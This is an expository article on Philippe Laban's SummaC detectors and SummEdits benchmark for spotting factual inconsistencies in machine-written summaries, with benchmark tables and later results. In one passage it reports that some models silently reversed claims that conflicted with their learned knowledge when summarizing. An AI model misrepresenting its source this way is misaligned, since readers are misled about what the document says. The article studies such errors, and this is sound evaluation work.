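# Philippe Laban's SummaC and SummEdits: detecting factual inconsistency in summaries

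## The problem of unfaithful summaries, and why entailment models first failed at it

Automatic summarization turns a long text into a short one that keeps its main content. Early systems mostly copied sentences from the document. Neural systems of the past decade write their own sentences, and this introduced the problem of fluent summaries that contain statements the document does not support.

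A summary is *factually consistent* when its source document supports everything in it. *Inconsistency detection* is the task of labelling a document-summary pair consistent or inconsistent. The computer scientist Philippe Laban has worked on this task since his doctorate, which he completed at UC Berkeley in 2021 under Marti Hearst and John Canny. He then joined Salesforce Research, and his Microsoft staff page now lists him as a senior researcher at Microsoft Research in New York. In *SUMMAC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) built detectors that check a summary sentence by sentence. SummEdits, which he and other co-authors released in 2023, tests whether large language models (LLMs) can spot small factual changes in a summary.

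### Consistency and truth

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, distinguish consistency checking from fact checking, which compares a claim with all available knowledge. A consistency check is narrower because it uses only the source document, which may itself be wrong.

A true statement can therefore make a summary inconsistent. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith becoming the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The article never gives the year of the election, but the journalist's own one-sentence summary and one model's output both include "2016". Although the date is correct, it is an inconsistency under the strict definition.

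Maynez and colleagues argued that a summarizer may draw on background knowledge as long as the result is true, much as a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game. Laban and colleagues were stricter and counted every unsupported addition as an error, partly because Maynez and colleagues had found that more than 90% of the additions from outside the document were false. With the models of 2020, the strict rule therefore rarely counted a true statement as an error.

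Under this definition, a consistent summary of a false document repeats the falsehood, and a summary that corrects it is inconsistent even though it may be truer than its source. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how models summarize claims that conflict with what they have learned. It used 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair shared a template, but the central claim agreed with what models have learned in one and conflicted with it in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the conflicting claim faithfully 66.7% of the time, 32.3 percentage points less often than the agreeing claim. Its failures include open refusals to summarize, which don't mislead the reader, but some other models reversed the claim without saying so.

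### What the errors look like

Some errors attach a statement to the wrong person or thing. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, give an example from a news sentence in which Prince George was about to become an older brother because the duchess was due to give birth. The model's summary described Prince George as "due to give birth to her second child". Negation errors reverse a statement. In one that Kryściński and colleagues created deliberately to train a detector, forecasters predict snow for Atlanta in the article but do not predict it in the summary. Other errors add invented details. One model in the study by Maynez and colleagues turned Zac Goldsmith into "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", though no Nigel appears in the article.

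Maynez and colleagues call an error *intrinsic* if it garbles material from the document and *extrinsic* if it brings in material from elsewhere. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, divided errors more finely, with separate categories for wrong times and places, pronouns that refer to nobody, and false links of cause or sequence between sentences. Kryściński and colleagues read the output of the summarizers of their day and found mostly wrong names, numbers and pronouns, and fewer wrong negations.

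### How often summarizers err

Laban and colleagues motivated their work by noting that, in some settings, even state-of-the-art models produced inconsistent summaries more than 70% of the time. They cite Pagnoni and colleagues, who had people annotate 2,250 machine-written summaries and found at least one error in 60% of them. The error rate varied widely between datasets. On CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news stories with summaries of about three sentences, 43% of the machine-written summaries contained an error, and the two strongest models had rates of 23% and 27%. On XSum, where the task is to compress a BBC article into one sentence, 92% contained an error, and the best model still erred in 83% of cases.

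XSum is an unusually difficult dataset because its reference summaries are the introductory sentences that journalists wrote for their articles, and these often contain true details missing from the rest of the text. A model trained on them learns to add details but not how to get them right. The 70% figure is best read as a historical result for this one dataset.

Recent models do much better, though it is hard to say exactly how much. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) collected summaries from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models between March and May 2026. They used four automatic methods to split each summary into small claims and check each one against the source document. Averaged over the methods, support scores ranged from about 72% to 80%, depending on the model and the dataset. Taken at face value, these scores mean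 that about 20% to 28% of the claims lacked support.

Human-written summaries, however, scored between 69% and 85% on the same test. They did worst on a set of popular-science articles, where every model scored higher. This is the "2016" problem again, because science writers explain things that the research paper leaves out. When Liu and colleagues let the checkers use the web as well, the human scores on that set recovered. So some of what these checkers flag is harmless background, and some is presumably flagged by mistake.

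Models still make factual errors. Liu and colleagues asked each model to write an abstract of their own paper, which was then unpublished. Claude Opus 4.6 replaced one statistic of agreement between annotators with another and counted eight linguistic measures instead of seven. GPT-5.4 named the wrong model as the one closest to human performance. These are the same kinds of entity and number errors as before, but a reader would catch them only by checking the paper. *Faithful by Design* (2026) examined summaries of clinical trials, where such errors matter more. Summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 1.55 for unsupported claims, on a scale where 3 means fully faithful and 1 means a clear violation.

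Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting such errors, publishes lower numbers. It told models to summarize more than 7,700 articles using only the passage provided, then ran its own detector on the summaries. In the edition published just after Gemini 3 Pro's release, the detector flagged 13.6% of that model's summaries, more than 10% of those by GPT-5 and by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 3.3% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which performed best.

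Vectara measures the share of summaries that are unfaithful, while Liu and colleagues measure the share of claims that lack support. One unsupported claim makes a whole summary unfaithful, so Vectara's rates should be higher. Yet even the 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro is well below the roughly 20% to 28% of claims that lacked support in the other study. The models, articles and instructions differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the detectors. Nobody can check tens of thousands of summaries against their sources by hand, so any estimate of how often models err depends on the detector's accuracy.

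### Entailment as a ready-made detector

Around 2019, models for *natural language inference* (NLI), also known as textual entailment, already seemed able to detect unfaithful summaries. NLI is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. For example, the premise "The committee approved the bridge on Monday" entails "The bridge has the committee's approval", contradicts "The committee rejected the bridge", and is neutral towards "The bridge will cost ten million dollars". Researchers had paid crowdworkers to write hundreds of thousands of such pairs, chiefly for the SNLI and MNLI datasets, and the best models came close to human accuracy on them.

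Entailment seems to fit the task of checking summaries almost exactly. The document is the premise and the summary is the hypothesis. The summary is consistent if the document entails it and inconsistent if the document contradicts it. A neutral verdict also counts as a failure, because a summary shouldn't contain claims that the document leaves open. Encouragingly, Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores followed human judgements of faithfulness more closely than ROUGE scores did. ROUGE, the standard measure at the time, counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary.

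Falke and colleagues tried to put the idea to use. A summarizer usually considers many candidate summaries before it outputs one, so they let an NLI model choose among the candidates. For a summary *S* with *n* sentences *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, they computed

$$\sigma(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{d \in D} N(d, s_j)$$

where *N*(*d*, *s*) is the probability, according to the NLI model, that document sentence *d* entails summary sentence *s*. Each summary sentence gets the score of its best support anywhere in the document *D*, and the summary gets the average. The candidate with the highest score wins.

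They first tried five NLI models on 107 articles for which crowdworkers had found both correct and incorrect candidate summaries. The summarizer's first choice was incorrect in 42.1% of cases. Reranking with two of the NLI models raised that share to 45.8% and 51.4%, and two others lowered it slightly. Only BERT, the newest and strongest of the five, lowered it substantially, to 28.0%. They did not have BERT available for the final test on 100 new articles, so they used ESIM, an older model. Reranking with ESIM raised the share of incorrect summaries from 26% to 29%.

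That result became the standard citation for the failure of NLI, but it is weak evidence. ESIM fixed 11 summaries and spoiled 14, a net loss of three in a hundred, which could easily be chance. This is better evidence that ESIM did not help than that NLI does harm. A second, more telling experiment paired each source sentence with two summary sentences, one right and one wrong. BERT ranked the wrong one higher 35.9% of the time and ESIM did so 32.4% of the time, compared with 16.1% for people.

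In one failure, the source sentence describes a house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser, which opened for inspection the day after his death. The faulty summary says the house "was built for inspection", and all five models assigned this at least a 96% probability of entailment. Nearly every word of the summary appears in the source, and Falke and colleagues suspected that NLI models rely on this kind of overlap. They also suspected that the models' training data was too unlike news.

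### Balanced accuracy and the 52% result

The other early failure depends on how one scores a detector. Plain accuracy misleads here because the datasets are so lopsided. In SummEval, one of the six annotated datasets that Laban and colleagues later gathered into the SummaC benchmark, 90.6% of the summaries are consistent; in another, Polytope, only 6.6% are. They therefore used *balanced accuracy*:

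$$\text{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

*TP* (true positives) is the number of consistent summaries that the detector labels consistent, and *FN* is the number it wrongly labels inconsistent. *TN* is the number of inconsistent summaries that it labels inconsistent, and *FP* is the number it wrongly labels consistent. The formula averages the detector's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

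Suppose 1,000 summaries come in SummEval's proportions, with 906 consistent and 94 inconsistent. A detector that labels every summary consistent has an accuracy of 90.6%, but its balanced accuracy is ½(906/906 + 0/94), or 50%, the same as for a coin toss. A detector that passes 90% of the consistent summaries and flags half of the inconsistent ones is more useful. Its accuracy is lower, at about 86%, but its balanced accuracy is 70%.

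Kryściński and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on 503 pairs they had labelled themselves, each consisting of a news article and one sentence from a machine-written summary. Its balanced accuracy was 51.51%. A second BERT model, trained on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, reached 52.07%. Both were barely better than random guessing, which would score 50%. Laban and colleagues cite the result as 52%.

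The test put NLI at some disadvantage. Before training, Kryściński and colleagues removed every neutral example from MNLI, so the model had no training examples of the category that invented details normally fall into. They also used the whole article as the premise, because they thought that comparing single sentences would miss facts spread across a document and pronouns whose meaning depends on an earlier line.

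### The rivals

Because NLI seemed unsuited to the task, researchers built specialised detectors instead. Question-answering methods such as FEQA and QuestEval generate questions from the summary, the document or both, answer them from each text, and treat differing answers as a sign of inconsistency. Classifiers such as FactCC, by Kryściński and colleagues, learn from artificial errors. For FactCC, a program made about a million examples by swapping names, numbers and pronouns in sentences from news articles or inserting "not" into them. Parsing methods such as DAE break the summary into grammatical relations, roughly who did what to whom, and check whether the document supports each one.

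FactCC scored 74.15% on the test where the MNLI model scored 51.51%, which made training on artificial errors look more promising. Kryściński and colleagues attributed the gap to differences between NLI data and news, much as Falke and colleagues had. Laban and colleagues suspected input length instead, because NLI models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences, while the articles in the FactCC test set average 33 sentences each. Input length could explain the MNLI model's low score but not the reranking failure, since Falke and colleagues had already compared the texts one sentence at a time.

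## SummaC: checking a summary sentence by sentence

Laban and colleagues tested their suspicion about input length by cutting both texts into sentences. Their method runs an ordinary NLI model on every pairing of a document sentence with a summary sentence, then combines the results into one score. They illustrate it with a document of four sentences and a summary of three, the last of which has no support in the document. When the NLI model read both texts whole, it gave a 91% probability that the document entailed the summary. On the twelve sentence pairs, it gave these probabilities:

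| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The first two columns of scores each contain a strong match. Nothing in the third exceeds 0.04, so the unsupported sentence stands out.

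### From twelve scores to one

SummaC-ZS takes the highest score in each column (0.98, 0.99 and 0.04) and averages them to 0.67. Without the third sentence, the summary would score 0.985. ZS stands for "zero-shot", because the detector has no trained parameters of its own. It uses the formula that Falke and colleagues had used for reranking, but with a stronger NLI model.

Averaging the three values to get the final score worked better in tests than taking the lowest, with a balanced accuracy of 72.1% against 68.8%. Although one unsupported sentence is enough to make a summary inconsistent, taking the lowest value presumably did worse because a single mistaken low score then gives a consistent summary a low final score.

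The maximum has a similar weakness. A news article may have 30 or more sentences, and SummaC-ZS ignores all but one of the scores in each column. Suppose the NLI model wrongly gave 0.95 to one pairing in the third column. The summary's score would rise from 0.67 to 0.97 and no longer reflect the summary's error.

SummaC-Conv uses the whole column. It sorts the scores into bins of equal width and counts how many fall into each. With five bins, the first column becomes [2, 0, 1, 0, 1] because two scores are below 0.2, one is between 0.4 and 0.6, and one is above 0.8. The third becomes [4, 0, 0, 0, 0]. The real detector has 50 bins. It multiplies each count by a learned weight, adds up the results to score the sentence, and averages the sentence scores. It has so few weights to learn that 10,000 of the million artificial FactCC examples were enough to train it.

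A stray 0.95 now moves one count from a low bin to a higher one, and its effect depends on the weight of that bin. Since 0.95 and 0.99 fall into different bins, training can give them different weights. Middling scores, such as the 0.43 in the first column, also affect the result. This protects only partly against stray high scores, because a stray 0.99 in the third column would look almost exactly like the genuine support in the second. SummaC-Conv is also harder to interpret, because a low score reflects a whole column of numbers, whereas a low SummaC-ZS score can be traced directly to the summary sentence that lacks a match.

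### The SummaC benchmark

To compare detectors, Laban and colleagues gathered six annotated datasets of news summaries. Four come from studies discussed above: CoGenSumm from Falke and colleagues, XSumFaith from Maynez and colleagues, FactCC from Kryściński and colleagues, and FRANK from Pagnoni and colleagues. The other two are SummEval and Polytope. The datasets used different annotation schemes, which Laban and colleagues reduced to a yes/no label. A SummEval summary, for instance, counts as consistent only if every annotator gave it full marks for consistency.

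Most detectors output a score, which a threshold converts into a verdict. Laban and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each detector on each dataset, using validation examples that were not in the test set. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Test summaries | Share consistent | SummaC-Conv | SummaC-ZS | QuestEval | Whole-document NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 400 | 49.8% | 64.7 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 57.6 |
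| XSumFaith | 1,250 | 10.2% | 66.4 | 58.4 | 62.1 | 57.5 |
| Polytope | 634 | 6.6% | 62.7 | 62.0 | 70.3 | 61.0 |
| FactCC | 503 | 85.0% | 89.5 | 83.8 | 66.6 | 61.3 |
| SummEval | 850 | 90.6% | 81.7 | 78.7 | 72.5 | 66.6 |
| FRANK | 1,575 | 33.2% | 81.6 | 79.0 | 82.1 | 63.6 |
| Average | | | 74.4 | 72.1 | 69.4 | 61.3 |

SummaC-Conv scored five points higher than QuestEval, the best earlier method, and both SummaC detectors beat QuestEval by a statistically significant margin. The artificial training data can't explain this lead, since the FactCC classifier was trained on the same kind of data and averaged only 62.8%.

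QuestEval's small lead on FRANK could be chance, but its lead on Polytope was clear. Polytope's labels may partly explain that lead. Laban and colleagues counted a Polytope summary as inconsistent if it contained any of five "accuracy" errors, including omission, where the summary leaves out something important. An omission does not make a summary factually inconsistent, but it can lower QuestEval's score, because QuestEval also generates questions from the document and the summary may lack the answers. SummaC checks only what the summary includes.

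SummaC is slower than a model that reads the texts whole, because it splits them up. On one graphics processor, it handled about 430 of the FactCC test articles a minute, while the whole-document NLI model handled 6,200. Question-answering methods are slower still, at 20 to 40 a minute. Speed matters most to researchers who want to use a detector's score to train a summarizer, because they have to run the detector many times.

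### How much of the gain comes from splitting

Laban and colleagues also varied how finely they split the two texts. The results support their input-length explanation for one NLI model but not for another. These are the balanced accuracies of SummaC-ZS, in percent:

| Document | Summary | MNLI model | MNLI+VitaminC model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 56.4 | 72.1 |
| Whole | Sentences | 57.4 | 73.1 |
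| Sentences | Whole | 58.7 | 68.4 |
| Sentences | Sentences | 70.3 | 72.1 |

With the model trained only on MNLI, splitting both texts adds 14 points. The second model was also trained on VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset that pairs claims with nearly identical passages, only some of which support them. For this model, splitting both texts adds nothing, and splitting only the summary works best. SummaC-Conv needs a document in several pieces to fill its bins, but with this model it scored about the same on paragraphs (74.3%) as on sentences (74.4%).

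A suitably trained NLI model can therefore handle a whole news article, and training data matters as well as splitting. But the two models also differ in architecture, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training data. A cleaner comparison uses two models of the same architecture and size, both reading sentence pairs. SummaC-Conv scored 62.4% with the model trained on SNLI, whose sentences are image captions, and 73.0% with the one trained on MNLI.

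Splitting the text into sentences also isn't enough if the NLI model is weak. An older model that Falke and colleagues had also tried scored only 56.9% in SummaC-ZS. This probably explains why their reranking failed even though it compared single sentences.

Laban and colleagues compared nine NLI models and made the best one their default. They seem to have run this comparison on the same test sets that produced the main result of 74.4%, which would inflate that figure slightly. The conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of model, because SummaC-Conv still beats QuestEval by more than three points with the plain MNLI model.

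### AggreFact and newer summarizers

Many of the summaries in the SummaC benchmark came from models that were already out of date. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022), Tang, Goyal and colleagues, including Laban, asked whether detectors did equally well on summaries from newer models. They built AggreFact, which combines nine datasets. They kept four from the SummaC benchmark unchanged, relabeled Polytope so that omissions no longer counted as inconsistencies, dropped CoGenSumm, and added four others. AggreFact groups the summaries by source (CNN/DM or XSum) and by the generation of the summarizer: models that predate the Transformer, early Transformers such as BERTSum, and the newest fine-tuned models of the time, such as BART and PEGASUS.

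On CNN/DM, SummaC-Conv scored 78.9% on the old models' summaries and 70.3% on the newest ones. Other detectors' scores dropped more. SummaC-ZS fell from 76.3% to 63.3%, and QAFactEval, a newer question-answering method, fell from 80.3% to 61.6%. Tang and colleagues suggest that the old summarizers made cruder errors, such as repetition, which are easier to detect. On XSum, SummaC-Conv's score barely changed, from 67.5% to 67.0%.

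SummaC-Conv's 70.3% was still the best result on the newest CNN/DM summaries, ahead of four ways of prompting ChatGPT. But that score relied on thresholds tuned separately for each dataset and each generation of summarizer. When Tang and colleagues gave each detector a single threshold, SummaC-Conv scored 61.0% on the newest CNN/DM summaries and 65.0% on the newest XSum ones. QuestEval then led on CNN/DM and DAE led on XSum, both with 70.2%.

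The two sources need different thresholds because their summaries differ in style. CNN/DM summaries stay close to the article's wording, so even a small departure may signal an error. XSum summaries paraphrase more freely and get low scores even when they are accurate. On a new kind of text, with no labelled examples for tuning, SummaC's results will probably be nearer the lower figures.

### Claims that combine several sentences

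Matching one document sentence at a time fails when a summary sentence draws on several. Suppose an article reports that the council has approved a bridge and, five sentences later, that work starts in May. The summary sentence "The council has approved a bridge, and work starts in May" is consistent, but neither document sentence entails all of it. Every score in its column may be low, and SummaC-ZS would then flag it. Laban and colleagues recognised this limit and tried splitting the document into two-sentence blocks. This raised SummaC-Conv's result only from 74.4% to 74.7%, and it cannot help when the two facts are far apart.

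Long documents make this harder. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) reworded summaries of stories and court judgments, and answers based on scientific papers, without changing their meaning. This shifted the scores of all six detectors they tested to some degree. The scores of both SummaC detectors changed when the text was compressed, which packs more facts into each sentence, and when a statement was rephrased as an equivalent negation. The detectors were generally less reliable on dense claims that overlap with many parts of the document.

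Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, trained small models specifically on claims that must be checked against several sentences of the source. One of their examples comes from an interview about airlines. The first speaker reports that airlines describe both weather and labour problems as beyond their control. The second accepts the excuse about weather but not the one about labour. A model's summary states that experts disagree with the airlines, without distinguishing weather from labour. To find the error, a detector has to combine the speakers' remarks and check the two excuses separately.

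Few training examples of this kind existed, so Tang, Laban and Durrett generated them in two ways. The first starts from a claim, which GPT-3.5 breaks into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together. GPT-4 then writes a document containing all these sentences, so the document supports the claim. Next, GPT-4 writes the document again without one of the sentences. The new version is very similar but usually no longer supports the claim, and a further check discards any version that still does.

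The second method starts from real news articles. GPT-4 summarizes each third of an article in one sentence. A program then deletes the article's sentences one at a time, and an automatic check records which facts the article no longer supports. Together the two methods produced 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 more from ANLI, a deliberately difficult NLI dataset. In a sample of 80 generated examples, about four in five labels matched the researchers' own judgement.

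For testing, they built LLM-AggreFact from the newest summaries in AggreFact and eight other datasets, mostly of claims written by LLMs, ranging from meeting summaries to search engine answers. Each detector had to use the midpoint of its score range as its threshold, though a separate test allowed tuning. The table includes AlignScore, the best earlier small detector, and shows balanced accuracy in percent.

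| Detector | Fixed threshold | Tuned thresholds | Cost of running the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | – | $107 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7 | 75.1 | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1 | – | $165 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | 72.2 | $0.20 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9 | 70.4 | $0.85 |
| SummaC-Conv | 62.1 | 71.3 | $0.85 |

MiniCheck-FT5, which has 770 million parameters, scored close to GPT-4 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. Most of its performance comes from the generated examples. Without them, it scored 59.9%, or 69.1% with tuned thresholds.

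SummaC-Conv beats SummaC-ZS only when its thresholds are tuned. SummaC-ZS averages probabilities, so 0.5 is a reasonable threshold for it, but probably not for SummaC-Conv, which computes its scores with learned weights.

Splitting claims into units smaller than sentences did not help much. When Tang, Laban and Durrett broke each claim into separate facts and checked them one by one, GPT-4's score rose from 75.3% to 75.6% and MiniCheck-FT5's fell from 74.7% to 73.3%.

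### Small detectors against LLMs in 2025 and 2026

LLM-AggreFact now has an eleventh dataset and a public leaderboard. A larger MiniCheck model, with 7 billion parameters, led the leaderboard at launch, according to *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports a score of 77.4% for this model, ahead of GPT-4o (75.9%) and about level with Qwen3-32B (77.6%), a general model more than four times its size.

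*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the six highest averages published by mid-November 2026 ranged from 77.8% to 79.5%. Four of the six models have 9 or 27 billion parameters, and the table gives no size for the other two. Hobbs and Hinson sell a rival system that combines three models and also scores 79.5%. Their 95% confidence interval for that figure is about two points wide, so the order of the top models means little. One of their three models, a general frontier LLM, scored 79.6% alone on a tenth of the test set, which suggests that frontier LLMs and the best small detectors perform about equally on this measure.

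Detectors with nearly equal average scores can make different errors. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Jev on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Jev, one of the six leaders, returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.8% and Jev 73.3%, and Jev cost 187 times less. But Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, while GPT-6 Astra accepted 14.1%. This difference matters more than the similar scores to anyone who uses a detector to stop errors reaching readers.

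Faulty labels may also make small detectors look better than they are. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from LLM-AggreFact and three other datasets, and judged about 16% ambiguous or mislabelled. After they removed or corrected these, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine models, behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 and two open reasoning models. It lagged most on claims that need several steps of reasoning. The search for bad labels may have favoured LLMs somewhat, because people reviewed only examples where at least one LLM had disagreed with the label. General models have since improved. In *InFi-Check* (2026), GPT-5 averaged 85.9 and GPT-4o 78.0 across six fact-checking datasets, on a measure that gives both labels equal weight, as balanced accuracy does.

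Progress has been slowest on CNN/DM summaries, which dominate the SummaC benchmark. On that part of LLM-AggreFact, SummaC-Conv scored 65.2% with a fixed threshold in 2024, and the six leaders of November 2026 score between 63.9% and 67.8%. These figures are rough because only 57 of the 558 summaries are unsupported. Hobbs and Hinson's system scores higher, at 76.5%, and checking sentences separately seems to be part of the reason. The system correctly classified 15 summaries that one of its component models had misclassified when given the whole summary. According to an analysis by AI agents, it got eight of those right because it checked the summary one sentence at a time.

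## SummEdits: testing language models with small edits

Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) found faulty labels in this family of benchmarks two years before Seo and colleagues did. In *SUMMEDITS*, they tested ten LLMs on the part of AggreFact that contains summaries from newer models. GPT-4 scored 73.6%, slightly above SummaC at 71.6% and below DAE at 76.0%. No detector reached 80%, which could mean that the task was hard or that some of the labels were wrong.

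GPT-4 labeled 101 summaries inconsistent that AggreFact's annotators had labeled consistent, and it explained each decision. Laban and colleagues hired an annotator to judge the explanations, and the annotator found 80 of them fully or partly correct. Even a partly correct explanation had to identify at least one real inconsistency, which is enough to make AggreFact's label wrong. GPT-4 was therefore right about roughly four in five of these summaries, and its score on AggreFact was too low.

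The paper puts the share of wrong labels at "7+%" in its introduction and at least 6% in its description of the audit. The true share is probably higher, because the audit could not find inconsistencies that both GPT-4 and the original annotators had missed, and it left out summaries that the annotators had rejected but GPT-4 had passed. However, a single person made the audit's judgements with GPT-4's argument in view, and a reader can accept a fluent argument for an error that isn't there.

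A second benchmark, DialSummEval, had a different weakness. Its annotators rated the consistency of dialogue summaries from 1 to 5, and detectors disagreed about those in the middle of the scale. Among summaries with an average rating of about 3, GPT-4 accepted 24.6% as consistent, while Google's PaLM 2 Bison accepted 78.7%. It is hard to tell which model was right, because a summary rated 3 may or may not contain an error.

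Laban and colleagues designed a new benchmark that makes each judgement easier for the annotator, instead of repairing AggreFact. Checking AggreFact's labels against GPT-4 finds mistakes only where the two disagree, and relabelling the whole dataset would give annotators the same difficult task of reading a long document and comparing every claim in the summary with it.

### How the benchmark is made

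The process starts with a document and a short summary of it, the *seed summary*. An annotator checks whether the document supports everything in the summary and whether the summary has other flaws, such as an incomplete sentence. Any problem disqualifies the summary, and only 58% of seed summaries passed.

Next, GPT-3.5-turbo, then the standard model in ChatGPT, writes many edited versions of the seed, ideally about 30, each with a few words changed. The project's code repository, Salesforce's *Factual Consistency in Summarization* (2023), includes one prompt for edits that should keep the summary consistent and another for edits that should make it inconsistent. The annotator who checked the seed then labels each edited summary consistent, inconsistent or borderline, whichever prompt produced it. Laban and colleagues dropped the borderline cases, about 6% of the total, in which the edit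 made the summary unclear or the label depended on interpretation.

Having one person do both steps saves most of the work. When annotators get to the edits, they have already read the document and know that the seed is sound, so they only have to judge whether a few changed words introduce an error.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reprints one of the shorter examples, a chat in which Ann tells Mike to buy butter. An edited summary in which she asks him to "acquire" or "fetch" butter is consistent with the chat, but one in which she asks him to buy ghee is inconsistent.

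### Size, agreement and cost

SummEdits contains 6,348 edited summaries in ten domains: news, podcasts, US bills, chat messages, scenes from Shakespeare, scientific abstracts, meetings, company earnings calls, sales calls and sales emails. All are in English, and most of the documents are under 2,000 words. ChatGPT wrote the sales calls and sales emails as well as their seed summaries. About 37% of the edited summaries are consistent. Consistent and inconsistent edits are almost the same size, with between three and four words inserted and as many deleted, so a detector can't use size to tell them apart.

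The benchmark is less varied than its 6,348 samples make it look. Nine of the domains began with 40 documents each, and given the 58% pass rate, the samples probably derive from 200 to 300 seeds. A model that misunderstands one document can lose points on dozens of samples, so small differences between models mean less than they would if every sample came from a separate document.

More than one person labelled 1,419 of the samples. Laban and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa averaged 0.82 with all three labels and rose to 0.92 after they removed every sample that any annotator had called borderline. This is high for the task, but removing the doubtful cases was bound to raise it. It also slightly overstates agreement for the rest of the benchmark, where only one person labelled each sample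 and a second would presumably have called a few more borderline.

The annotation took about 150 hours and cost about $3,000, or $300 per domain. Laban and colleagues estimate that a domain of similar size would cost $6,000 by older methods. They assume 600 summaries, a rate of $20 an hour, and the 30 minutes of annotator time per summary that Pagnoni and colleagues reported for FRANK. The SummEdits annotators needed less than a minute and a half per sample. But FRANK's annotators also sorted the errors into detailed categories, which takes longer than giving a yes/no label. The twentyfold saving also comes partly from reusing documents, since 600 edits may be based on only two dozen of them.

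### The scores of 2023

Every LLM received the same short prompt, without worked examples. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent, with the AggreFact results for comparison.

| Detector | AggreFact | SummEdits, average | SummEdits, US bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 76.0 | 55.7 | 55.1 |
| SummaC | 71.6 | 58.8 | 55.7 |
| QAFactEval | 73.9 | 65.7 | 54.4 |
| Davinci-001 | 53.3 | 51.9 | 50.2 |
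| Cohere Command-XL | 63.1 | 55.1 | 52.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | 60.3 | 56.1 | 52.6 |
| Claude 1.3 | 50.6 | 59.8 | 52.1 |
| Davinci-002 | 54.3 | 60.1 | 53.9 |
| Bard | 62.7 | 63.7 | 58.3 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 57.0 | 69.0 | 62.0 |
| Davinci-003 | 64.8 | 70.7 | 59.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 70.2 | 71.3 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4 | 73.6 | 82.4 | 71.1 |
| Human estimate | – | 90.9 | 87.5 |

The claim in the paper's abstract that most LLMs performed "close to random chance" is too harsh. Only three of the ten LLMs were within seven points of 50%. Two more scored about 60%, and the other five scored between 63.7% and 82.4%. The claim is more accurate for the bills, where half of the LLMs scored below 54%.

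The specialised detectors lost the lead they had held on AggreFact. Laban and colleagues suggest that these detectors are calibrated to news, the domain on which researchers usually test them, and report that all three did best there. In their table, this is true of DAE and QAFactEval, but SummaC scored higher on earnings calls (64.4%) than on news (62.1%). Unfamiliar subject matter can't be the whole explanation, because SummaC's score on news is well below its AggreFact score, which also comes from news. The small size of the edits probably matters more, since a summary sentence with one name changed still closely resembles the document sentence that supported it before the edit.

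US bills were the hardest domain for GPT-4 by a wide margin. It scored 16 points below the human estimate of 87.5%, twice the average gap, although that estimate was also among the lowest for any domain. GPT-4's next-lowest score was 80.1%, on sales emails.

### Which edits are hardest to detect

Laban and colleagues divided the inconsistent edits into four types. An edited summary can contain several types, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100%. The last two columns give balanced accuracy in percent, and the average covers all 13 detectors.

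| Type | Original statement | Edited statement | Share of inconsistent summaries | GPT-4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity modification | An alliance with the Volscians endangers Rome | An alliance with the Romans endangers the Volscians | 78% | 82.2 | 61.4 |
| Antonym swap | A method helps when training data is limited | A method helps when training data is abundant | 48% | 81.3 | 62.9 |
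| Hallucinated fact | Staff must delete TikTok from work devices | Staff need not do so, but should still remove it from personal devices | 22% | 87.0 | 64.1 |
| Negation | A sales agent explains insurance plans and pricing | A sales agent explains insurance plans but not pricing | 18% | 92.7 | 69.7 |

Negations were the easiest to detect, perhaps because an inserted "not" usually contradicts the document outright, while changing a name or adjective is subtler. The differences between types are approximate because GPT-4 assigned the types. On 200 samples, its tags matched one researcher's fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. The types also overlap. The TikTok example counts as a hallucinated fact but also contains a negation.

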